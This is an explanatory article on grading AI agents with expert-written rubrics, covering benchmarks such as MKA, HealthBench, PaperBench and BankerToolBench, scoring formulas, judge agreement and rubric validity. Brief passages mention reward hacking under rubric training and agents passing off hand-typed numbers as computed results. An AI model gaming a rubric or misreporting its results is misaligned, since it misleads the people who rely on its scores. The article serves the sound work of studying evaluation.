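# Rubric-based supervision of AI agents without outcome checks, and how rubrics are written and validated

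## What a rubric is and why agents are graded with one

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a person or a model uses to score a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and AI researchers now grade the output of agents this way. Agents are language models that complete tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a file system. They build financial models, write research reports and change code, and much of that work has no answer key.

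*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model from scratch. In one task, the agent has to forecast a company's three financial statements for every day of ten years, value the company, and answer 130 numerical questions. A human modeller would need about nine hours. The 130 answers can be checked against a key, but no key can show whether a colleague could follow the workbook's formulas or move its start date. Of more than 20 agents, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly, and its workbook still failed. The agent had typed in the dates and the ten-year horizon as fixed values, and the workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially.

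Rubric grading is usually contrasted with outcome checks in software, which test the final result against ground truth. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. A program runs the project's tests on the agent's change, which passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others, as Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

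Even here, tests are an imperfect measure of whether a change is good. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers' judgments were also noisy. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, so METR reports its results relative to that baseline. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points to tests that developers wrote to validate one specific change, which makes them a poor standard for other solutions to the same problem. FrontierCode, a newer coding benchmark, combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers, according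 to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Runs, deliverables, criteria and judges

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every tool call and its result. The deliverable is whatever files, messages or changes the agent leaves behind. The agent's account of the result can differ from the actual result. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

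A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with a weight on each that sets how much it counts. The judge is the model, agent or person that decides whether the deliverable meets each criterion. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, has an average of 71 criteria per task, with weights from 1 to 5. In one example task, the agent uses maps, elevation data and an asset register to screen a city's council buildings for rooftop solar panels, then writes a report that ranks the best five. The rubric for that report has 62 criteria. The benchmark's judge is an agent that opens the files, looks at the rendered pages, inspects spreadsheet formulas and returns a pass or fail with a justification for each criterion.

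This judge never receives the task's input files and doesn't need them, because each criterion states the expected value, tolerance or property. In effect, the experts have split an answer key into the rubric's criteria. So rubrics and outcome checks are not sharply distinct, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally treats an outcome check as a rubric with a single criterion that a program can verify.

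### Two meanings of "outcome-agnostic"

Some researchers call a rubric "outcome-agnostic" when it produces a score without an outcome check. The phrase covers two quite different situations.

Sometimes there is no ground truth to grade an agent against, as when the question is whether a workbook is easy to audit. A forecast can be checked against what happened, but often weeks or months too late to be useful. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, therefore score an agent's searching, evidence and reasoning before the event happens. In other settings, the outcome could be recorded but rarely is. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) uses about 152,000 segments of real work with coding agents, of which 6% have a label for whether the project merged the code and 4% for whether the code survived.

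In the other situation, the ground truth exists but the researchers keep it from the judge. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, ran agents on tasks with known results, then had a judge mark each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable from the trajectory alone, so that knowing a run had failed could not influence its verdicts. They then compared the verdicts with the results to see which criteria picked out failing runs, a check that is possible only when outcomes are known. Researchers can also withhold the outcome for practical reasons. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) deals with cases where looking up the true result is expensive, slow or, in a live system, destructive.

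There is a case for ignoring the outcome even when it is easy to check, because agents can get it right by luck. Chai and colleagues examined 150 trajectories on 30 prediction-market questions and found that runs with a reasoning error predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without one. They conclude that bad reasoning cannot be detected from outcomes. The finding also raises the question of why the errors should be scored if they don't make the forecasts worse. Their training result partly answers this. After training on the rubric's scores, the better of their two models on this test cut its Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities, so lower is better) from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions that had since resolved.

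### What the judge looks at, and how finely

The judge in *MKA* scores the deliverable without seeing the trajectory. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, the judge reads only the agent's final message and ignores any files the agent made. The forecasting rubric applies to the trajectory. A judge that sees only the deliverable gives a guessed figure the same credit as a calculated one, while a judge that sees only the trajectory may approve of careful work that ends in a wrong answer.

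Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide an assessment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adapts three levels from education. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each dimension. The forecasting rubric is analytic, with five dimensions that each have three items scored 0, 1 or 2. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no statement.

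Most of the agent rubrics in this field are atomic or close to it. One reason is that a judge's scores have less room to vary on a yes-or-no question. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for rubric scoring, tested a model judge on 100 chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on the yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded scales, though it was usually within one step. This evidence is only suggestive because the test included just one yes-or-no criterion.

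The word "rubric" and much of the method come from education, where researchers studied how to write and check criteria for decades before anyone applied them to language models. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, used a written list of principles to supervise a model's behaviour. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes such a list as basically a safety rubric, with the advantage that developers can change the rules without collecting new human preference data. In 2023 OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* supervised the individual steps of a model's mathematical reasoning instead of only the final answer, and Chen and colleagues' survey lists it among the early process-level methods. *Rubrics as Rewards* then trained models to increase their rubric scores, which makes reward hacking possible, where the score rises while the work gets worse.

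### From verdicts to a score

Let w be the weight of a criterion, and let p be 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. The score is

S = Σ(w · p) / Σw

so it runs from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues both use this formula. It gives dense feedback: a nearly finished report and an empty one get different scores, where a single pass-or-fail check would fail both.

Here is an invented rubric for an agent that reads three warehouse leases and writes a memo recommending one.

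- The memo gives the five-year cost of each lease to within 1%. Weight 5.
- The memo recommends one lease and supports the choice from the contracts. Weight 4.
- The memo mentions that the tenant can leave lease B after two years. Weight 2.
- The memo fits on two pages. Weight 1.

A memo that overlooks only the exit clause scores (5 + 4 + 1) / 12 = 0.83, while one that gets only the costs wrong scores 7/12 = 0.58. With equal weights both would score 0.75, although wrong costs make a memo close to useless. In a starker example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

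Penalties need a small change. Add a fifth criterion, "The memo attributes to a lease a term that the lease does not contain", with weight −4. "Met" now means that the flaw is present, and this is easy to get backwards; *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes a special instruction to the judge about it. The sum on top covers all the criteria, but the sum underneath covers only the positive weights, because a perfect memo earns all of those and triggers no penalty:

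S = Σ(w · p) / Σ(positive w)

If the first memo also invents a contract term, its score drops to (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.50. A four-page memo that invents a term and earns no points would score −4/12, or −0.33. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) allows negative scores, while Rao and Callison-Burch raise them to 0.

Gunjal and colleagues avoid the problem by wording the pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and giving them positive weights. As a side effect, an empty response earns more credit. If the fifth lease criterion were reworded this way, with weight +4, a blank page would score (1 + 4) / 16 = 0.31, because it is short and invents nothing. With the negative weight, it scores 0.08.

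### Measuring agreement

A score's accuracy depends on the verdicts it is computed from, so researchers compare a judge's verdicts with those of a human expert or another judge. For example, two raters might each judge the same 100 criteria.

| | Rater B: met | Rater B: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: met** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Rater A: unmet** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

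They agree on 80 of the 100, a raw agreement of 0.80. But both raters say "met" 70% of the time, and two people doing that at random would often coincide: on "met" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and on "unmet" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

F1 treats one rater as correct and measures how well the other one finds a given verdict. It equals twice the number of hits, divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. For "met" this is 120 / (120 + 10 + 10) = 0.86, and for "unmet" it is 40 / (40 + 10 + 10) = 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.76. Kappa and macro-F1 are useful because raw agreement can be high even when a rater gives every item the same verdict. If rater B marked everything as met, raw agreement would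 still be 0.70, but kappa would be 0 and macro-F1 would fall to 0.41.

Agreement rates for real judges vary widely. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two different models grade research reports, the models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts with a kappa of 0.53, almost exactly the figures in the invented table. Singh and colleagues found that the *MKA* judge agreed with human experts on 96.2% of verdicts, against 57.6% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.91. They measured this on high-weight criteria from 50 tasks, so the result may not hold for minor formatting checks.

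The *MKA* judge tends to be lenient. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those that experts had passed. The spreadsheet judge of Poeltl and colleagues has nearly the same accuracy, 96.4%, but missed 11.1% of the violations that experts found in agents' workbooks. It missed only 3.4% of the violations that the researchers had planted by hand, so real mistakes seem to be harder to spot than planted ones.

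Small error rates also add up over a long rubric. If each criterion were wrongly failed at the *MKA* rate, independently of the others, a flawless deliverable with 71 criteria would pass all of them only about 22% of the time. For this reason, Singh and colleagues don't report how often an agent meets every criterion. Poeltl and colleagues report a pass rate, but they allow a few violations at each level of importance.

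### Reliability is not validity

Kappa and F1 measure reliability, which is whether another rater would reach the same verdicts. Validity is whether the score tracks the quality people care about. Drawing on measurement theory, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. For example, any two raters will agree on whether a memo fits on two pages, so a rubric made entirely of such criteria would have near-perfect kappa but be useless for choosing a lease.

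The same caution applies to *MKA*, where human experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts. Singh and colleagues attribute this to criteria that specify objective facts, such as computed values and required fields. This agreement is good evidence that the criteria are clear, but it does not show whether they are the right criteria in the right proportions.

Aich and colleagues tried to test the proportions directly with the content validity ratio, a statistic from 1975 for which a panel votes on whether each criterion is essential. With n "essential" votes from N panellists, the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), so four votes out of five give 0.6 and a unanimous panel gives 1. They then checked whether the criteria with higher ratios also had higher weights. In 10 of 48 rubrics by human experts, the criteria that the panel thought less essential tended to have more weight. The panellists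 were five personas generated by GPT-5.5, so the finding shows that human authors and a simulated panel disagreed about what matters. It would take real experts to judge who was right.

A rubric can also be tested more crudely, without a panel, by scoring work that is obviously bad. Poeltl and colleagues report that returning the input workbook unchanged would generally earn around 50% on their rubric, because so many of the criteria concern structure and format. Better agreement between raters would not lower that score. Their pass rule guards against the problem because a workbook cannot pass unless all its final answers are correct. Under that rule, the best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

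## HealthBench and PaperBench: expert criteria as a list and as a tree

In spring 2025, OpenAI released two benchmarks whose rubrics researchers have since widely copied. HealthBench scores a model's replies in 5,000 medical conversations, and PaperBench scores agents that try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. In both, experts wrote the criteria for each task, and a language model grades the results. A HealthBench rubric is a flat list of criteria with points attached, while a PaperBench rubric is a tree that divides broad goals into small checks.

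OpenAI collected more than 60,000 physician verdicts to test HealthBench's judge, and researchers in Japan and China have since run similar tests. These tests make HealthBench relevant here, even though it doesn't involve agents.

### A list with positive and negative points

Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer gains 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". Both examples come from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench questions to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The questions in the study had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid.

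As in the warehouse-lease example, an answer's score is the points it collects divided by the positive points available. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the example of a clinician whose haemophilia patient has a joint bleed that won't stop. They list four criteria and grade their own company's medical assistant on them:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
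|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | no | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Gives specific dosing for factor replacement | +8 | no | 0 |

The total is −3 out of 25, or −0.12. If the same answer had opened by telling the clinician to call a rapid response team, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The difference is so large because two criteria count the same omission, once as a lost reward and once as a penalty. That may be right for an emergency, but in a flat list every extra criterion about a topic adds to that topic's weight, whether or not the rubric's writer intends it.

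Researchers who use HealthBench differ on when to raise a negative score to zero. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) average the scores first and raise only a negative average to zero, so a harmful answer lowers the model's overall score. The code that Ravichandran and colleagues publish raises each answer's negative score to zero before averaging, so a harmful answer counts no worse than an empty one.

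Penalties also depend on which errors the physician anticipated. Agnoli and colleagues found that, of the AI Overviews for which a rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% made that claim. A response loses no points for an error that no physician anticipated unless a general accuracy criterion covers it.

### Testing the judge against physicians

To test the judge, OpenAI used 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether a referral to emergency care appears early and clearly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the results. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and nearly all cases have exactly two graders.

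OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. On a random sample of 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. So the judge agrees with physicians about as well as another physician would. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the physicians don't agree with each other very well.

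The physicians' figure follows almost directly from two facts in the data: they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Suppose that two physicians grade each of 1,000 cases. Both will say "met" on about 657 of them and "unmet" on about 117, and they will split on the other 226. Using the formula for F1:

F1 (met) = 2 × 657 / (2 × 657 + 226) = 0.85

F1 (unmet) = 2 × 117 / (2 × 117 + 226) = 0.51

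The average is 0.68. Nearly all of the weakness is in the "unmet" verdicts. When one physician marks a criterion as unmet, the other agrees only about 51% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that 0.709 does not really reflect a limitation of the model, because this disagreement caps the score any judge can reach. There is a cap, but it is higher than 0.709. In the same 1,000 cases, a judge that matched every unanimous verdict would have a macro-F1 between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it ruled on the split cases. GPT-4.1 must therefore also have contradicted physicians on cases where they agreed.

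### What the low ceiling means

A judge with this level of agreement can stand in for one more physician, and its verdicts are about as unreliable as that physician's. This is tolerable for comparing models, because random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of verdicts, although a consistent lean towards leniency would not. Such a judge is a poor basis for deciding whether a single answer is safe. The test also can't show that a judge is better than a typical physician, because a judge's score falls when it correctly disagrees with a physician.

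Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that a few harsh graders or badly worded criteria cause the disagreement between physicians. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria account for 15.8% of it, but for no more than 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. The clearest cause they found was missing information. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, and on 13% when it had no such gap, even if the medical question itself was uncertain. But missing information explains only about 3% of the disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the rest could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

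The test is large but covers only the 34 shared criteria. Most of a HealthBench score comes from criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, and these may be easier to judge. For example, it may be easier to decide whether an answer mentions antibiotics than whether it hedges appropriately. Experts in *MKA* agreed almost perfectly on the factual criteria, which also suggests that such criteria are easier to judge.

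### Replications in Japan and China

Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, with 1,022 criteria, to Japanese medicine. A language model drafted the changes, a specialist physician chose or rewrote each one, and two more physicians reviewed the result. The reviewers also graded one model answer per conversation, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements to produce a reference set of 997 verdicts.

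Against this reference, the best of nine judges, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, reached a macro-F1 of 0.851. The two physicians reached 0.756 against each other. This comparison favors the judge, because it was scored against a cleaned-up reference, while each physician was scored against the other's raw verdicts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), from China, uses a fairer design. Three chief physicians grade the same answers, and the researchers compare each physician's grades with the shared verdict of the other two, bringing in a fourth physician when those two disagree.

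The more troubling results from Japan show that translated criteria can penalize correct answers. An earlier project, *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), had simply machine-translated all 5,000 conversations. To see what translation misses, Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with a translated rubric and with the adapted one. In one conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a user has acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted one.

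In the conversations that needed no changes, verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording had changed and 7.3% of those with identical wording. The second figure measures how inconsistent the judge is. The ranking of 18 models still stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.82, so a stable leaderboard is weak evidence that a rubric is valid.

Some of the faults were in HealthBench from the start. One original rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 for stopping the same one. Hisada and colleagues trace over a third of the problems they corrected during quality control to defects in the original rubrics.

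Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) in China built *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 cases, and tested it with HealthBench's method. Every case has 30 unweighted criteria. Two separate groups of physicians, 135 people in all, graded the same answers from 11 models, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model. As a grader, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.76 against the two groups, and a small model that the researchers had trained on physicians' verdicts averaged 0.83. Agreement was higher than in HealthBench but far from complete. *LiveMedBench* (2026) applies the same measure to two physicians and an automated judge on 50 cases.

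Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases themselves. Other physicians graded these answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria (34%). GPT-5.2 met 52% of the criteria over the whole benchmark, even though its grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than the physicians. The model's answers may be better, but a long checklist may also reward a thoroughness that working doctors don't aim for.

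The researchers used the physicians' average as a threshold. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores zero, and each criterion from the tenth onwards adds 1/21 of the full score. This prevents an answer from getting a respectable score by meeting scattered criteria, and it lowers GPT-5.2's score from 52% to 33%.

### HealthBench scores since 2025

On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models, GPT-5 scored 0.46 in 2025, and GPT-5.2 later scored 0.42. Ravichandran and colleagues report 0.68 for their company's assistant, which searches medical sources before it answers. The Japanese study includes newer models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 leading at 0.63 and GPT-6.1-Sol at 0.57. Hisada and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with scores on the original rubrics.

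Answer length complicates any comparison of HealthBench scores, because most criteria reward an answer for containing something. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Apertus-70B, on medical data and raised its HealthBench score from 39.4% to 49.3%, but its answers also became longer. OpenAI's evaluation code provides an adjustment that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. With this adjustment, the gain shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6.

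### A tree of requirements for each paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to grade agents rather than conversations. Its tasks come from 20 papers at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent receives a paper and has to write code that reproduces its experiments, without seeing the authors' code or the rubric. When it finishes, the researchers copy its work to a fresh machine and run a script that the agent must supply, so that it can't pass off hand-typed numbers as results.

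The root of each rubric states that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Beneath it are the individual contributions, which are divided into increasingly specific requirements. Rubric writers keep splitting a requirement until they estimate that an expert who knows the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. Only the requirements at the ends of the branches, called leaves, receive a verdict. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper.

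Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's original authors then corrected it over several rounds. This took weeks per paper. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. The authors also clarified details that the papers left out and helped decide which results mattered most, which the engineers would otherwise have had to guess. Starace and colleagues tried having models write the rubrics, but the models of the time could not do it reliably.

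Leaves come in three types. A code leaf is met if the source code appears to implement something correctly, an execution leaf if a step actually ran, and a result leaf if the output agrees with the paper, for instance if removing one component lowers accuracy in every configuration. Result leaves are outcome checks inside a rubric, and a submission that satisfies all of them has by definition replicated the paper. The other two types give partial credit to agents that don't get that far.

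### From the leaves to the root

Each requirement has a weight that sets its importance relative to the other requirements under the same parent. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, so the formula for a flat rubric applies at every level.

Here is an invented tree for a paper that claims to shrink a neural network without losing accuracy.

- **The method is in place.** Weight 1.
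  - Code exists to choose which connections to remove. Code leaf, weight 2. Met.
  - Code exists to retrain the smaller network. Code leaf, weight 1. Unmet.
- **The main experiment supports the claim.** Weight 3.
  - Code exists to compare the two networks. Code leaf, weight 1. Met.
  - The comparison has run on all the datasets. Execution leaf, weight 1. Met.
  - The smaller network is as accurate as the original. Result leaf, weight 2. Unmet.

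The first branch scores 2/3, or 0.67. The second scores (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.50. The root scores (1 × 0.67 + 3 × 0.50) / 4, or 0.54.

A leaf's share of the total score is the product of its shares at each level. The result leaf makes up 2/4 of a branch that makes up 3/4 of the root, so it is worth 0.375 of the score. The first branch would still be worth a quarter if the author split it into 50 leaves. This solves the problem with flat lists, where the topic with the most criteria tends to dominate. It matters for PaperBench, whose largest rubric has 1,815 execution leaves and only 22 result leaves.

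The tree has its own weakness because it averages all its scores, so no single failure can reduce the total to zero. The order of the branches partly shows which requirements depend on earlier ones, but the rubric does not record these dependencies exactly. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics do so.

### JudgeEval: testing the judge leaf by leaf

Grading one submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so PaperBench needs an automated judge. The judge grades one leaf at a time, reading the paper, the requirement and the relevant files from the submission. If there are too many files to fit in its context window, it ranks them first. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers that people had graded leaf by leaf.

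With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the judge reached an F1 of 0.83 and cost $66 per submission. The larger o1 scored 0.84 and cost $830, while GPT-4o scored only 0.73 and cost $120. Random guessing scores 0.49. Starace and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost about $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

The gap between 0.83 and HealthBench's 0.71 doesn't show that replications are easier to judge than medical advice. JudgeEval treats the human grades as correct and gives no figure for agreement between two human graders, so its ceiling is unknown. The researchers also didn't test the judge on submissions designed to fool it.

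The results by type of leaf are more informative. The table shows the PaperBench leaf counts, the judge's F1, and the scores of o1 when it was prevented from finishing early. The human column shows the best of three attempts, on three of the papers, by people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs.

| Leaf type | Leaves | Evidence the judge reads | Judge's F1 | o1 | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
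| Code written | 3,674 | source code | 0.72 | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| Code executed | 4,076 | source code and run log | 0.82 | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Result matched | 566 | run log and output files | 0.94 | 0.0% | 8.9% |

The judge performs best when it compares an output with a published result and worst when it must decide from the code alone whether an implementation is correct. Result leaves make up only 7% of the total, although their weights can give them a larger share of the score.

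### Replication scores since 2025

In PaperBench's original tests, the best agent in the main set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On the three papers that humans also attempted, o1 scored 26.6% and the best humans scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work. These figures are now out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce a paper's results from the authors' own code, the top score in 2024 was 21%, and a late-2025 model reached 78%. The benchmark's maintainers have declared it solved.

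Replication from scratch remains harder. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks, and agents were weakest at checking the results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gives agents an hour on a single graphics processor and uses a rubric judge to score them. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest baseline, and agents did worse on more recent papers. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) extends partial credit to the social and behavioural sciences, with 3,128 checkpoints for 39 replication tasks.

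### Grading code without running it

Running every submission is expensive, so Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version called PaperBench Code-Dev. It grades only the code leaves, without running the submission, which cuts the cost of grading from $66 to about $10. It also directly tests supervision without outcomes, because its grades can be compared with the full benchmark, which records what happened when the code ran.

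Starace and colleagues point out that nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it. If that were possible, code leaves could be enough, because with truly correct code the experiments would run and the results would match. In the invented tree, scoring only the code leaves raises the root from 0.54 to 0.92, because the second branch rises to 1 while the first stays at 0.67.

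For o1, the correlation between the code-only score and the full score was r = 0.48. Squaring this gives 0.23, so the code-only score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Even that may overstate the relationship, because the full score includes the code leaves, which guarantees some correlation. And since o1 earned almost nothing on result leaves, we can't tell from this correlation whether better code led to better results.

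The correlation is limited evidence because it comes from one model, o1. PaperBench scores also vary widely between runs on the same paper, and the judge is least accurate on code leaves. Both kinds of noise would weaken the correlation even if good code usually led to good results. Today's agents run and debug their code far more successfully than o1 did, so the relationship may have changed.

The gap in the scores is harder to dismiss. Judged by the code leaves alone, o1 seemed more than 40% of the way to replicating the papers, but it matched almost none of their results.

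## BankerToolBench: how bankers wrote and checked over 100 criteria per task

PaperBench's rubric writers could ask a paper's own author which results mattered. No one has the same authority to say what matters in a financial model or client presentation, so professionals who may disagree with each other have to write the rubric. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of investment bankers worked through such disagreements to write theirs.

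The benchmark has 100 tasks like those banks give junior staff, such as valuing a company in Excel or preparing slides for a client. The agent receives a request, a folder of files, and tools for looking up market data and company filings. A task took bankers five hours on average, and up to 21. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the nine models in the original tests, averaging 58%, and bankers rated none of the AI deliverables they reviewed as ready to send. This kind of work is still hard for newer models. *DeepFinance* (Hahn and colleagues, 2026) has 21 longer finance tasks with an average of 84 expert criteria each, and the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria.

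According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, everyone who wrote the BankerToolBench paper works for Handshake AI, which places experts with AI labs to help train and evaluate models. The company therefore stands to gain if labs believe that good grading takes a lot of expert time. It has published the tasks, rubrics and judge, so outsiders can check the work.

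### Drafting the rubrics

Committees of bankers first graded each other's deliverables, and some made by AI agents, without a rubric, pointing out whatever they thought was wrong. They then sorted the flaws into six categories, and every criterion in the benchmark belongs to one of them. The table shows the criteria counts for 13 rubrics that the researchers later used to test their automated judge.

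| Category | What its criteria check | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Client readiness and presentation | formatting, naming, polish | 466 |
| Technical correctness | method, formulas, key figures | 354 |
| Instruction following | required files, assumptions and formats | 229 |
| Transparency and auditability | sources, disclosed assumptions | 161 |
| Internal consistency | matching names and numbers across files | 135 |
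| Risk and compliance | caveats, downsides, disclaimers | 11 |

Presentation has the most criteria, but senior bankers wanted technical correctness to carry the most weight. These 13 rubrics have only 11 risk criteria in total, so at least two rubrics have none. This contradicts one version of the paper, which states that every rubric contains several criteria from each category.

The open grading also showed that different bankers noticed different flaws in the same deliverable. Lau and colleagues conclude that a rubric needs many criteria, since a short list by one banker would miss much of what another would catch. But the committees struggled to agree on long lists, and their rubrics "varied haphazardly between similar tasks", so a score of 60% on one company valuation might not mean the same as 60% on another.

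The project then gave the bankers criteria drafted by a language model, which they could adapt to each task. Senior bankers also set targets for the weight and number of criteria in each category. For common types of task, the bankers got templates in which they only had to fill in the key values, such as the amount of debt in a leveraged buyout (a takeover paid for largely with borrowed money).

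These aids made the rubrics more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. If four committees write the same criterion independently, that is some evidence that it matters, but the evidence is much weaker if they all adapted the same draft. If the draft omits a check for some flaw, every rubric based on it may omit that check too.

Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. The bankers kept finding flaws that shorter rubrics didn't cover, and most rubrics grew to more than 100 criteria. The counts differ between versions of the benchmark. One version of the paper gives an average of 150 per task, while the 13 rubrics in the table average 104.

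### The review chain

At least four bankers work on every task. The first writes a request based on a job they did at their own bank, then completes the task to produce a reference deliverable. The researchers also run an AI agent on the request, so that the banker can compare the two results before writing the rubric. A second banker reviews everything, and the two go back and forth until both are satisfied. Two more bankers then vote to accept or reject the task, and a single rejection sends it back to the second banker. Before each human review, a language model looks for problems such as redundant criteria. Many draft tasks did not pass this process.

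The 172 bankers who built the tasks had to pass an assessment and spend a day learning to write rubrics. BankerToolBench calls the rubric writers "veteran" bankers, but the median experience of the 172 was 2.8 years, and only about 13% were vice presidents, directors or managing directors. They know the junior work well but have less experience deciding whether it can go to a client.

The reviewers check that each criterion is:

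- **atomic**, so that it makes a single check;
- **self-contained**, so that a judge needs no other document to know what counts as a pass;
- **unambiguous**, so that two judges would read it the same way;
- **unique**, so that no other criterion covers the same point;
- **general**, so that it isn't fitted to one particular AI output.

One of the benchmark's real tasks is to value Uber with a discounted cash flow model, which estimates what a company's future cash flows are worth today. Suppose a banker proposed this criterion for it:

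> The valuation is correct and clearly laid out, with the 12% discount rate in cell C14.

This is a bad criterion in almost every way. It makes several checks at once, so a judge wouldn't know what to do with a workbook that passes only some of them. It doesn't give the correct valuation. Two judges could easily disagree about what "clearly laid out" means. And the cell reference comes from one particular workbook, although the discount rate would be just as good in cell D9. Here is a better version:

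- The model discounts cash flows at a rate of 12%.
- Discount periods follow the mid-year convention, from 0.5 years for 2025 to 6.5 years for 2031.
- Total enterprise value (the value of the business, including its debt) is $84,508.5 million, within 5%.
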